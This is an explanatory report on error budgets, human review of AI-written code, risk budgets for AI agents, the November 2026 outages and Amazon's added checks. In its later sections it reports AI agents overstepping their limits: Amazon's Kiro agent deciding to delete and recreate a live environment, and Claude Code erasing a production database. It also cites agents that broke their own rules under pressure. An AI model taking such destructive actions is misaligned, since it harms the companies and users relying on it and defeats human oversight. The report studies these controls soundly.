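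Deliberate slack can also turn into waste. *Organizing for Reliability* retells a story about a gun drill in which one soldier had no apparent task. A veteran of the First World War explained that the soldier's job was to hold the horses, which the drill no longer used. *Slack in the infrastructure of intensive care units* adds that workers may trust extra safety barriers too much, and that new equipment and procedures create new interactions. A company that protects a review step therefore still needs to count what the step catches.

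### A firm that sells speed

A shop that promises fast refunds resembles a carrier at war more than one in training, because stopping delays what it has promised to customers. The cost may still be small. At 8 cases an hour, an approver who halts the pipeline for an hour delays 8 refunds. If each delay costs the shop $1 in goodwill, a false alarm costs $8, and the shop could afford 250 of them for every stop that prevents a $2,000 run of bad payments. But the manager will see every false alarm and may never learn what a good stop prevented, so she needs to promise in advance, as the Navy does, that she won't hold false alarms against anyone.

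Speed can itself be a reason to keep spare capacity. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter in Google's book on running large software services, describes a storage system with two kinds of users. Engineers provide plenty of slack on the machines used by programs that answer people's requests, because those programs need almost empty queues. Programs that analyze data in the background can use machines that run near full load, at perhaps 10 to 50 percent of the cost. Each team picks the level of service it needs and can see what the slack costs.

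The refund shop could do the same by keeping spare approvers for urgent cases and letting other cases wait. As long as a person must approve each payment, the shop can't promise short waits without approvers who are sometimes idle. But if the shop is free to drop the approval, it can move even faster that way and no longer has this reason to keep spare approvers. To preserve that reason, the people who want speed must stand to lose something if the approval is dropped.

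### How an error budget works

Google gives teams working on its own software an error budget, which is an agreed amount of failure per period. Once a team has used it up, releases stop or slow. Error budgets are part of site reliability engineering, in which specialist engineers keep a company's online services running.

The team starts with a target, such as 99.9 percent availability, and the remaining 0.1 percent is its error budget. Over thirty days, or 43,200 minutes, the service may fail for 43.2 minutes. Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives (Google)*, a talk by a Google speaker, rounds this to 43 minutes a month. A team can also count failed requests. Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, uses the example of a game service that receives a million requests in four weeks and may fail 1,000 of them.

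The team then adds up its failures over a moving 30-day window. Suppose the service fails for 30 minutes on day 1 and for 15 on day 10. The total is 45 minutes, so releases stop until day 31, when the first failure drops out of the window. Under Thurgood's policy, the team may still release security fixes and repairs for the most urgent faults. If one incident uses more than 20 percent of the budget, the team must investigate it and commit to addressing its root cause.

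Stopping releases makes sense because changes cause roughly 70 percent of outages, according to Thurgood. Stopping releases also changes what developers want. Google says it judges developers mainly on how fast they deliver and reliability engineers on how steadily the service runs, so developers push for more releases and reliability engineers resist. Without an agreed measure, the result may depend on who negotiates better.

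With an error budget, a developer who skips tests risks blocking her own next release, so she has a selfish reason to release carefully. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* mentions trying a change on 1 percent of users as a way to save budget. A faulty release that fails every request for 40 minutes uses almost all of a 43.2-minute budget, but one that reaches only 1 percent of users in that time uses 0.4 minutes.

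An error budget also lets organizations use up slack. Google wants a service to exceed its reliability target only slightly, because extra reliability costs money and delays new features. It calculates that raising availability from 99.9 to 99.99 percent is worth only $900 to a service with $1 million in revenue. Woods's law predicts that organizations will turn every improvement into more speed, and an error budget explicitly allows this up to an agreed limit.

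The limit holds only if managers respect it. TechBeacon's *SRE in practice* says the method needs discipline from developers and product owners. Google Cloud (2018) calls a release freeze a drastic last resort and suggests alternatives, such as an agreed shift of work from features to reliability. Thurgood's policy lets a team continue with features if a company-wide network problem caused the outage, and it sends disputes to the chief technology officer. A team in a hurry can therefore argue about whose fault a failure was, but it has to argue this to someone, whereas the shop's approver could start skimming drafts without asking anybody.

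Companies besides Google use error budgets. GitLab's *Engineering Error Budgets* says the firm's contracts with customers may specify an availability target, and that missing it may cost the firm money and damage its reputation. That risk gives GitLab's managers a reason from outside the company to take the budget seriously.

### A budget of wrong refunds

Suppose the refund shop has grown to 10,000 refunds every four weeks and wants 99.5 percent of them to be right, which allows 50 wrong refunds in that period. If 2 percent of drafts are wrong and the shop uses the same independent checks as in the earlier example, its choice of review determines how soon it reaches 50.

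| Drafts that a person reads | Expected wrong refunds in four weeks | Budget runs out |
|---|---|---|
| All | 40 | Not in this period |
| The most doubtful fifth | 60 | Day 24 |
| None | 80 | Day 18 |

Once the shop's budget for wrong refunds runs out, people must go back to reading every draft. This rule gives a sales manager who wants instant refunds a reason to ask for better drafts before she asks for less review. With 2 percent of drafts wrong, she loses instant refunds after 17 days. If engineers cut that share to 1 percent, the automated check alone lets 40 wrong refunds through, which is within the budget, so she can keep instant refunds all month.

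The rule as stated acts too late to keep total wrong refunds at 50. After the budget runs out on day 18, the approvers still miss about 15 more before the period ends. To stay within 50, the shop would have to restore full review after day 7, when it had counted only 20.

### Errors the budget misses

The shop can count only the errors that somebody finds. Customers complain when a refund is too small but tend to keep quiet when it is too large. If half of the wrong refunds are too large and nobody reports them, a shop without human review pays 80 wrong refunds and counts 40. The error budget appears intact, so the shop never brings the approvers back. Thurgood's policy requires a team to work on reliability if uncounted errors would have broken the target, but the requirement takes effect only after someone discovers those errors.

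The shop could check a random sample of payments afterward. If an auditor who catches every error reviews 500 of the 10,000, she should find about 2 errors when the true total is 40 and about 4 when it is 80. That difference is too small to rely on, because about one time in four she would find 2 or fewer even when the true total was 80. A sample of 2,500 would separate the two cases much better, but reviewing it at 6 minutes per payment would take 250 hours.

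Errors may also take time to discover. If each wrong refund takes three weeks to surface, the shop without review uses up its budget on day 18 but doesn't find out until day 39, after paying about 110 wrong refunds.

Counting errors ignores how bad they are. Google compares an address book that fails to show some profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger. The number of failed requests may be the same, but Google thinks the second case would justify shutting down the whole service. The refund shop could count dollars instead. If the average wrong refund costs $40, the budget of 50 errors becomes $2,000, and one mistaken payment of $40,000 uses up twenty budgets. Counting dollars would record the size of that loss accurately, but only after the money had been paid out.

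For rare and severe errors, the shop needs a limit that applies before the payment, such as a cap on each refund. Caps on single actions fail when many agents act together. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) simulates a fleet of purchasing agents, each with its own spending cap. In its example, fifty agents see the same supplier raise its prices and all buy at once. Every purchase passes its own check, but the fleet exceeds its total risk limit by 2.4 times on average, and by 48 times when it has a thousand agents. Fifty refund agents could exceed their total limit in the same way if a delivery company wrongly marked a truckload of parcels as lost.

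The paper proposes a shared ledger that an agent must consult before it acts. The ledger reserves part of the remaining budget for the loss that would be left if the action went wrong and the company undid what it could. It confirms the amount if the action goes ahead and releases it if the agent cancels. An action that would exceed the limit doesn't start. Setting the right amount is hard when many agents are likely to be wrong for the same reason, and the paper calls this the central open requirement. Its results come from a simulation, and real agents may act together more or less often than the simulated ones.

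### Staged autonomy and protected reviewer time

Under staged autonomy, an agent starts with few permissions and gains more as its record improves. Telukunta and colleagues propose tying these permissions to an error budget. The company lets the agent do more on its own while most of the budget remains. As the budget shrinks, people make more of the decisions, and once it is gone, the company stops expanding the agent's role. The budget counts ordinary failures, actions outside the agent's permitted scope, policy breaches and cost overruns. The company can find some of these in its logs before a customer complains, so it would learn of trouble earlier than the refund shop does.

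A good record takes longer to establish for severe errors than for common ones. If a run of checked cases contains no errors, we can be about 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below 3 divided by the number of cases. The shop therefore needs 600 clean cases to show that fewer than 0.5 percent of refunds are wrong, and an approver needs 60 hours to check them. To show that a ruinous error happens less than once in 100,000 refunds, the shop needs 300,000 clean cases. At 10,000 refunds every four weeks, collecting that many takes more than two years, and a new model would make most of the record out of date.

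Some limits don't depend on a long record. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a 2026 paper on agents that run computer networks, recommends limits on an agent's tool calls, text processing, time and risk. An agent that reaches a limit must stop, hand the case to a person or undo its work. It must also stop if required evidence is missing or its observations keep conflicting. A separate program should enforce these limits, since the agents that Jiang and Tang tested broke more of their own rules under pressure.

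A pipeline that hands cases to people can still overload them. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) therefore treats human attention as a budget of its own, alongside money and risk. It suggests choosing the plan with the highest score:

score = expected value − λ × cost − μ × expected loss from failure − ν × human attention

The company chooses the weights λ and μ. Suppose a task is worth $500, uses $50 of computing, carries an expected loss of $100 and needs 8 hours of review. With both weights at 1 and review time at $30 an hour, the task scores $110. At $50 an hour it scores minus $50, and the company shouldn't give the task to the agent in this form. When a reviewer is almost fully busy, an hour of her time costs more than her wage, because every other case waits longer. If the company leaves human attention out of the calculation, the agent will look cheaper than it is.

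Protected reviewer time turns this into a rule. If an organization allows 200 hours of review at 6 minutes a case, the pipeline may send its approvers 2,000 cases and must hold the rest. Because the time per case is fixed, a shortage of reviewers creates a visible queue instead of rushed work, which hid the staff shortage at the bank Oliva and Sterman studied. A manager who sees the queue can hire another reviewer or slow the agents down, though she may also abolish the rule.

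The 2026 work on such budgets for agents consists mainly of designs and simulations, and there is little evidence that companies use them. Partial versions include the restricted agents that Pan and colleagues found and the observation period that Anthropic advises for its code-approval service. Claude Code's auto mode is closer to a budget, because it goes back to asking the user after repeated blocks. But that limit applies to a single session, so a company that wanted last week's blocks to reduce an agent's freedom today would have to keep count itself.

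## Whether faster delivery with less review causes more failures

Software companies usually record who wrote each code change, who reviewed it and whether anyone later undid it. Researchers can use these records to study what happens when a company delivers faster and cuts back on change review, in which a person reads a finished change before the company uses it.

### Approval boards before AI

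The best-known finding from before the spread of AI supports less review. *Accelerate* (2018), by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, is based on more than 23,000 survey responses from people who build and run software. Teams that needed a manager or board outside the team to approve each change released less often and took longer to put changes into use and to recover from failures, yet the share of their changes that failed was no lower. Teams did better when they had no approval process or when colleagues reviewed each other's changes. Forsgren, Humble and Kim recommended review by colleagues, backed by automated tests, so their finding is mainly evidence against approval by outsiders.

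They attribute this to the size of releases, because small, frequent changes are easier to check and undo. Suppose 1 change in 100 is faulty and a team makes 20 changes a week. If the team releases them one at a time, it knows which change caused a failure and can undo it without touching the others. If the changes wait for a weekly board meeting and go out together, the release has an 18 percent chance of containing a fault. The expected number of faults is the same, but the team now has to search 20 changes for the cause, and undoing the release also removes the good changes. A review step can therefore add risk by making releases larger.

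A correlation in a survey can also hide a benefit of review boards, because companies with fragile systems have more reason to set one up. Suppose 10 percent of their changes would fail without a board, compared with 5 percent at other companies. If boards prevented half of the failures, both groups would report 5 percent, and the survey would show no link even though the boards worked. Respondents also estimated their own failure rates, and a company that doesn't look into small failures can honestly report few.

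### AI adoption and unstable releases

The research behind *Accelerate* continues at DORA, a Google program that surveys software teams every year. It measures throughput (how much a team delivers and how fast) and instability (how often releases fail or need unplanned repairs). According to DXCoach's *AI Impact Brief*, a marketing page that summarizes the surveys, DORA's 2024 data predicted a 1.5 percent drop in throughput and a 7.2 percent drop in stability for every 25 percent increase in AI adoption. Respondents nevertheless thought their code quality had improved. The page's explanation, which fits *Accelerate*, is that developers put more code into each change when they use AI, so each release carries more risk even if the code is no worse.

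A year later, DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) found that AI adoption now improved throughput, reversing the earlier result, but still increased instability. The survey reached nearly 5,000 people (Faros AI, *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*), and the industry analyst firm RedMonk (2025) notes that 90 percent of them used AI at work. Nathen Harvey of DORA told TechTarget it was no surprise that throughput improved first, because teams are always under pressure to move faster and "stability kind of comes second".

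Harvey is describing production pressure, but the surveys can't separate it from other explanations. Teams that rely heavily on AI may also have newer products or more impatient managers, and either could make their releases less stable. Faster delivery alone can't explain the link in both years, because in 2024 AI use was associated with both less stable releases and slower delivery.

*The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026), a post on a personal blog, takes three figures from DORA's 2026 report on the return on investment in AI. Incidents per pull request (a developer's proposal to merge a finished change into the shared code) rose by 242 percent, incidents per month rose by nearly 60 percent, and in DORA's model the share of changes that fail rose from 5 to 6 percent. The first two figures can't describe the same teams over the same period unless the number of pull requests fell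 by more than half, but the post says that teams did more work. The two figures probably come from different measurements, and the 242 percent figure is a poor summary of the results.

The effect of the modeled rise in the failure rate from 5 to 6 percent depends on the volume of changes. A team that makes 1,000 changes a month at the old rate has 50 failures. If AI doubles its changes and 6 percent fail, it has 120, though the doubled volume would have produced 100 even at the old rate. A manager who tracks failures per change may see a slight decline in quality, while customers experience more than twice as many failures.

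### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records from one mid-sized software company instead of a survey. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set its engineers the goal of doubling their merged pull requests within twelve months using AI. The company paid for the tools and did not limit their use. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

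Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, or 2.09 times the earlier level. To estimate how much of this rise AI caused, the study compares the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. The main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so He and colleagues are more confident that AI raised output than about the size of the increase.

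Review did not keep up. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. AI reviewed about 19 percent of pull requests at the start and 84 percent at the end. Applying the human shares to the growth in volume gives a rough picture of the change:

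| Human review | Per 100 earlier pull requests | Same period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Such an approval can follow a careful reading that found nothing, and the records don't show which ones did. Still, this is the pattern to expect if each reviewer had a fixed amount of time for careful reading and passed the rest quickly, as staff at the lending center Oliva and Sterman studied did with their orders.

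Review also took longer for AI-written changes. He et al. compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. Those the company had labeled as AI-written took about 20 percent longer from the first human review to merging and drew about 9 percent more comments, but they did not go through more rounds of revision. Reviewers evidently did not approve AI's work more readily than other work of the same size. The company kept its pace by merging a growing share of changes without human review, and late in the study it began approving some changes automatically.

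### What a flat revert rate can miss

None of this produced a visible jump in failures. The share of pull requests that revert, or undo, an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after one of their AI-written changes was merged. The merge rate fell from 91 to 85 percent, so the share of pull requests not merged rose from 9 to 15 percent, though He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat.

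These results are evidence against the view that less review quickly causes serious failures. Written comments disappeared from 18 of every 100 pull requests. If one in ten of those comments had been catching a fault serious enough to cause a revert, and nothing had replaced them, the share of pull requests reverted should have risen by almost 2 percentage points. Either the lost comments had rarely caught such faults, AI reviewers caught the faults instead, or the code had fewer such faults to begin with.

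Even if the failure rate stays flat, shipping more changes can cause more harm in total. At the usage levels of April 2026, the study estimates that each developer's reverts had grown by 40 percent and pull requests by 80 percent, so the rate of reverts fell by about a fifth. Bug fixes grew faster than either, by 160 percent. Some of those fixes may have repaired old defects that developers finally had time for, and others may have repaired new defects that AI had introduced, but the company's records don't distinguish the two.

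A team also reverts a change only after someone notices the fault and traces it, and even then the team may write a fix instead. The study would mostly miss faults that take months to appear, because the share of pull requests written by AI rose fastest after November 2025 and the data end in April 2026. The revert rate counts a misspelled menu the same as a day without email. It also doesn't measure what reviewers learn about how the code works by reading it, which helps when someone has to repair it in a hurry.

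He and colleagues designed their study to estimate how AI affects output. They report that review declined but did not test the effects of that decline. Their company was also unusually well placed to benefit from AI, yet even there the increase in output was small and statistically uncertain in code repositories created before 2022. Many other companies depend on old code of this kind.

### More code than releases

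The company in that study let work bypass its reviewers. Elsewhere, most of the extra code seems to have piled up before release. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined records of AI use with the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who adopted AI with similar ones and followed both groups over time. Commits, or saved changes to the code, rose by 40 percent with tools that complete a line as the developer types, by 140 percent once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180 percent with agents that work on their own.

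However, the number of projects rose by only 50 percent, and the number of releases by 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues also found somewhat more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use. They attribute the gap to steps that still depend on people, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which is low and means that one can't easily replace the other. In the standard formula, with equal weight on both, doubling AI effort while human effort stays the same raises output by 21 percent, and unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26 percent.

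If commits are spread evenly across releases, 2.8 times as many commits in 1.3 times as many releases means about 2.2 times as many commits per release. That would go against *Accelerate*'s recommendation to keep releases small, and it would fit the explanation for DORA's instability result. This is only an inference, since developers may be committing smaller changes more often or writing code for projects that never release anything.

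Demirer and colleagues measured output, not failures, so their data can't show whether the human steps that hold back releases are useful slack or waste. A manager who has paid for the tools will probably see those steps as a bottleneck either way. The company that He and colleagues studied shows one way to remove it.

### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026, a run of large outages turned this into a public dispute. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) lists nine between November 12 and 17, at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, Workday, Anthropic, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency, Apple and Marriott. Many people suspected that AI agents were the cause. The day after its outage began, Microsoft said it "was a technical issue not related to cyber or AI / agents" (NDTV Profit, *'Recovery Is Underway'*, 2026).

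According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), a July change to the gateway servers that connect users to email and other services introduced a defect that made the servers stop responding under heavy load. On November 12, part of the gateway's capacity was offline for planned maintenance, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved onto the email gateway, and North American demand was at its daily peak. Microsoft says its system could normally have handled all three at once.

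The July change went through a conventional process, spreading worldwide over several weeks under Microsoft's safe deployment procedure, and then ran for more than three months without trouble, according to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage*. Load tests missed the defect because they used older, weaker machines, on which it was less severe. Slow, staged release is one of the best forms of slack a software company has, but it reveals only faults that appear under the conditions present during the rollout.

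Redundancy then spread the failure. When a server stopped responding, the system sent its traffic to healthy ones, as it does in an ordinary breakdown. With 14 percent of the servers offline, each remaining server carried 16 percent more load than usual. If another fifth of the original fleet had failed, the increase would have been 52 percent. All the servers had the same defect, so each failure made the next more likely. Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage* reports that more than 80 percent had stopped within two hours. This comes close to what Perrow called a normal accident, in which ordinary conditions interact in an unforeseen way and there is no time to stop the spread.

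The outage also shows a limit of the argument for small, easily reversed changes. Microsoft's usual methods couldn't quickly reverse a change that was several months old, so engineers had to write an update that restored the earlier code and install it on groups of servers. A team can easily undo a small change if the fault appears within hours, but after three months other work may depend on the change, and nobody is watching it anymore.

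Other operators gave different causes. The FAA halted departures nationwide after about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds overloaded old network equipment, and investigators suspected a newly installed router. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) quotes the agency's head as having "zero evidence of anything AI-related". Hürriyet Daily News' *Chase, United restore services after technical outages* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug in its internal systems. At Workday, which runs payroll software, services at the backup site unexpectedly wrote to the live databases. Apple blamed an internal update, and the NSA blamed a software patch. Hochstein found no public explanation of the technical fault at Anthropic, United or Marriott.

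### What to blame

The operators know most about their own systems, but they also have an interest in how the public understands the failure. Microsoft, for example, sells AI agents. In its final report, it goes further than in its first statement and rules out AI tools as a cause, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). The claim is specific enough that Microsoft would be embarrassed if it proved false. But it doesn't establish whether the company had enough experienced people to find the fault quickly. Gongloff (2026) raises that question in *Microsoft discovers AI can’t keep the email going* because Microsoft had cut jobs and offered buyouts to a large part of its staff that year. He concedes that nobody could yet say whether the missing employees would have helped, and he counts everyone who was offered a buyout as having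 left.

AI may also have contributed less directly, by increasing the number of changes that companies have to make. Senator Mark Warner argued in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) that AI now finds security flaws so fast that companies are under enormous pressure to patch them immediately, often all at once. Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days* reports that Microsoft fixed about 1,400 flaws in one monthly update, compared with about 170 a year earlier. If total checking time stayed the same, each fix would get about an eighth as much time as before.

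This account of how slack disappears explains few of the November outages so far, though it is plausible and doesn't require any agent to misbehave. Hochstein points out that reports explicitly tied only the NSA's outage to patching a vulnerability. Microsoft's defect came from a fix for an earlier problem, and the FAA's trouble apparently began with new hardware.

The cluster of outages does not prove a common cause either. The head of an AI security company told the Los Angeles Times that so many failures in so few days could hardly be coincidence, while Herbert Lin of Stanford thought a common cause very unlikely but could not exclude one. Calculating the odds requires knowing how many outages of this size occur in a normal week. News coverage distorts that count because, after email and air travel have failed, reporters also cover smaller problems, such as a hotel chain's customers being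 unable to sign in. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) includes an October power failure at a data center in London, which code review could not have prevented.

An investigator who blames any of these outages on a lack of review would have to show that a reviewer with more time would have caught the fault. This is doubtful in Microsoft's case, because the defect appeared only under heavy load on servers with many processor cores. Better load tests would have been more likely to find it than another reviewer. An outage that follows a full review also doesn't show that review is useless, because nobody records the outages that review prevented.

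A company could settle part of the question by randomly assigning comparable low-risk changes either to a human reviewer or to automated review alone, then counting the failures over several months. To reliably detect a rise in the failure rate from 5 to 6 percent, it would need roughly 8,000 changes in each group. The company that He and colleagues studied handled more than ten times that many in total. A trial of this size could not measure the effect on rare disasters. If one change in 100,000 causes a major outage and less review doubles the risk, each group would need more than 2 million changes.

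### From code changes to live actions

AI produces more code changes than people can read closely, and at least one company responded by having people read a smaller share of them. Its revert rate did not rise, but DORA's broader surveys link AI to less stable releases. None of the studies separates the effect of removing human review from the effects of larger changes, higher volume and new tools.

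Even the reassuring part depends on the protections around a code change. Automated tests run before anyone merges it, the company can try it on a few users first, and engineers can usually restore the old version. These protections can limit the damage if a reviewer misses a fault. An agent that acts directly on a live system may have none of them. In the refund shop, the approver's review is the last step before the money is sent.

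The case for small steps applies only partly here. A single refund is small and easy to check, as *Accelerate* would recommend, but it is hard to undo. The pipeline can also repeat the same mistake hundreds of times before the first customer writes in, so many small actions can have the effect of one large release. The shop would also have no revert rate to use as a warning, since overpaid customers tend not to report the error.

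Human approval of each action would not necessarily work better than change review, since most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command they were shown. Whether the company can undo the action matters more. An agent that edits files in a project with a full history is in much the same position as the developers in these studies, so a company can reasonably use the results to decide how much of the agent's work to review. But a low revert rate in software is almost no guide to how much review a company can safely remove for payments, deletions and messages to customers.

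## Whether organizations put slack back after an accident

Managers can usually see what a check costs but not what it prevents. After an accident, the losses are visible too, for a while. If companies then restore slack and keep it, accidents limit how much slack economic pressure can remove. If they cut it again once the alarm fades, the accident has only interrupted the loss of slack. Rasmussen's model predicts that companies will cut the restored slack wherever nobody keeps defending it.

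Amazon is a useful test because it added checks after two sets of incidents about three months apart. The company and the press disagree about AI's role in both sets.

### The Cost Explorer disruption

In mid-December 2025, a service interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS) affected Cost Explorer, a tool that customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times blamed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. According to GeekWire's summary of the newspaper's report, four people familiar with the matter said that the interruption lasted 13 hours, that engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

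Amazon published a rebuttal blaming user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). The company argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. It also stressed that the disruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer asked about it.

The Financial Times also reported a second incident, and Amazon called the claim that it affected AWS entirely false. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The two sides therefore seem to disagree more about where in the company the incident happened than about whether it happened.

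Both accounts of the December disruption can be true. Kiro may have chosen to delete the environment and been able to because of the misconfigured role. If the agent's judgment was the problem, a person should approve its destructive actions, but if the permissions were too broad, Amazon should narrow them. Narrower permissions would also protect against a careless engineer.

*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes a similar accident outside Amazon. Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website. Because of a small setup mistake on a new laptop, the agent treated the live site as safe to delete and erased a database with years of course material. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS. He too blamed the user, but he meant that he had removed the safety checks himself by letting the agent both make the changes and carry them out.

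Amazon says it added numerous safeguards after the December disruption, including mandatory peer review for access to production (live) systems. The company announced no end date for this human check. It is unclear whether a colleague reviews each use of the access or only the decision to grant it. If colleagues review only the decision, an agent could still take hundreds of actions after a single review.

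Amazon says it took these steps because it tries to learn from every incident, not because this one did much damage. If so, a company can restore a check after even a minor failure.

### The retail outages of March 2026

The next incidents were much larger. According to NDTV's summary of Business Insider's report on internal Amazon documents, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout on March 2, 2026, and the company recorded about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. Amazon lost another 6.3 million orders in an outage on March 5. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, adds that this outage lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices. The Financial Times counted four high-severity incidents in one week.

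Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of technology for Amazon's retail site, announced temporary practices that would add "controlled friction" to changes in the site's most important parts. For 90 days, engineers working on about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which can directly affect customers, had to get two people to review their work. They also had to record each change in an internal approval tool and use an automated system that applied Amazon's reliability rules.

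According to the same documents, the March 5 outage followed a change that someone released without going through the formal documentation and approval process. Amazon therefore already had a check that might have prevented the outage, and part of the reset was to make engineers use it. Evidently, a company can lose slack even while the rule that provides it remains in force.

The dispute over AI concerns both the cause of the incidents and the remedy. The Financial Times saw two versions of a document for a meeting on March 10. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted that reference before the meeting. The two versions alone don't show whether Amazon wanted to hide an embarrassing cause or a colleague checked the draft and found the claim unsupported.

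Amazon replies that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that the Financial Times corrected some of its first claims. In the one incident involving AI tools, an engineer followed bad advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Business Insider linked the March 2 outage partly to Q, Amazon's AI coding assistant, so that outage may be the same incident. Amazon's denial about AI-written code does not cover an engineer who enters a wrong instruction from an AI tool without checking it.

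Fortune (2026) relayed the newspaper's report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon says it introduced no new approval requirement for engineers who use AI, and it repeated this denial in Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. The denial is compatible with the reset that Business Insider described, because the reset's two-person review applies to every change to the most important systems, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

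Amazon also admits in its statement that its systems let one team's error "have broader impact than it should have", which is close to what Perrow means by tight coupling. A second reviewer may catch such an error before release, but if both reviewers miss it, the extra review does nothing to limit how far it spreads.

The company says the March incidents did not involve AWS, so the peer review it introduced after December may never have applied to the retail systems. An organization can restore slack in the department that had the accident without fixing the same problem in other departments.

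### Whether two reviewers are enough

Suppose one careful reviewer catches half of all faults. Two equally careful reviewers who work independently would catch 75 percent. But if each relaxes because a colleague is also reading, and each catches only 30 percent, the pair catches 51 percent, so the company pays for twice as many reviews and gets almost the same protection as from one careful reviewer.

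The second review also takes up someone's time. If reviewers are already busy, engineers must submit fewer changes, the company must find more reviewers, or the reviewers must read faster. Treadwell's phrase "controlled friction" suggests he was willing to accept fewer or slower changes, at least on these systems.

An Amazon engineer told Nolan in March that people there were becoming so reliant on AI that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether". One anonymous account isn't enough to show how thousands of engineers review code, and the remark isn't specific to the 335 systems.

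Even a willing reviewer may not know enough about a system to catch an error in its code. David Loker of CodeRabbit, a firm that sells code review software, told Nolan about code from an AI assistant that looked valid but was based on false assumptions about the company's system. He said the code might have passed a quick review and would have crashed the company's live database. A second quick review by someone who lacked the same knowledge would have added little.

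### After the 90 days

If the 90 days began with the meeting on March 10, they ended around June 8. Amazon's is the best-documented case of an AI-using company restoring slack, but the company does not appear to have announced whether it then dropped the two-person rule, extended it or made it permanent.

If the rule did lapse in June, that alone would not be drift, because Treadwell had called the practices temporary from the start. The Indian Express' *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages* quotes his promise of "more durable solutions including both deterministic and agentic safeguards". Deterministic safeguards are programs that apply fixed rules and give the same answer every time, while agentic ones use AI models. The plan was for human reviewers to catch problems until automated checks could take over. The important question is whether those checks existed by June and caught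 as much as the reviewers had.

A calendar date is a poor basis for deciding when to lift restrictions imposed after an accident. A company that averages two major outages a year has a 61 percent chance of having none in 90 days if its new controls do nothing, and a 78 percent chance if they halve the risk, so a quiet quarter is weak evidence that the controls work. Companies also tend to impose restrictions after an unusually bad week, so the next few months would probably look better even without new controls. An error budget at least ties the end of a restriction to a measured record, although it also has trouble with rare disasters.

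By autumn, Amazon's attention had moved to getting its engineers to use AI. On October 27, it published a memo to its software engineers, which Terkowitz (2026) introduces in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. The engineering leaders who wrote the memo are certain that AI will be at the center of software engineering, and they urge anyone who has not yet started using it to do so as soon as possible. They want to judge engineers by long-term results for customers, but concede that these arrive late, are hard to measure and are hard to separate from other trends. The benefits of a second reviewer also arrive late and are hard to measure or separate from other trends.

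A week later, Bishop (2026), in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*, reported that an AWS team called Velocity Labs had gone from the idea for an open-source AI model to its release in less than a week. The company clearly still values speed. But AWS was outside the retail reset, and a fast project can still have thorough reviews if it is small enough or has enough reviewers.

Amazon's outages do not yet show whether organizations put slack back after an accident. On the morning of Black Friday, November 27, one tracking site received 1,452 complaints about Amazon in an hour, compared with about 62 normally, according to International Business Times' *Amazon Down On Black Friday*. Amazon had not given a cause that morning. Complaints can rise because a system is broken or because holiday traffic makes pages load slowly, so the episode is not evidence that Amazon removed its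 checks too early.

### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

Two AI developers went further than Amazon in 2026 and stopped some work. One of them, OpenAI, withdrew a long-horizon model, meant for long tasks, from internal use after incidents and later restored it with monitoring.

Withdrawing a model is the most complete form of slack, because a model that nobody runs can do no damage. But employees lose the model's help every day, which gives the company a strong reason to end the withdrawal. Monitoring lets the work continue. If it examines a session only afterward, as in the designs Carlucci and colleagues analyzed, it can help prevent a repetition but can't stop the first harmful action.

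Anthropic paused some of its training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error, and then resumed most of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Most safety measures add work for people who are already busy, but this one takes people away from the products that bring in revenue.

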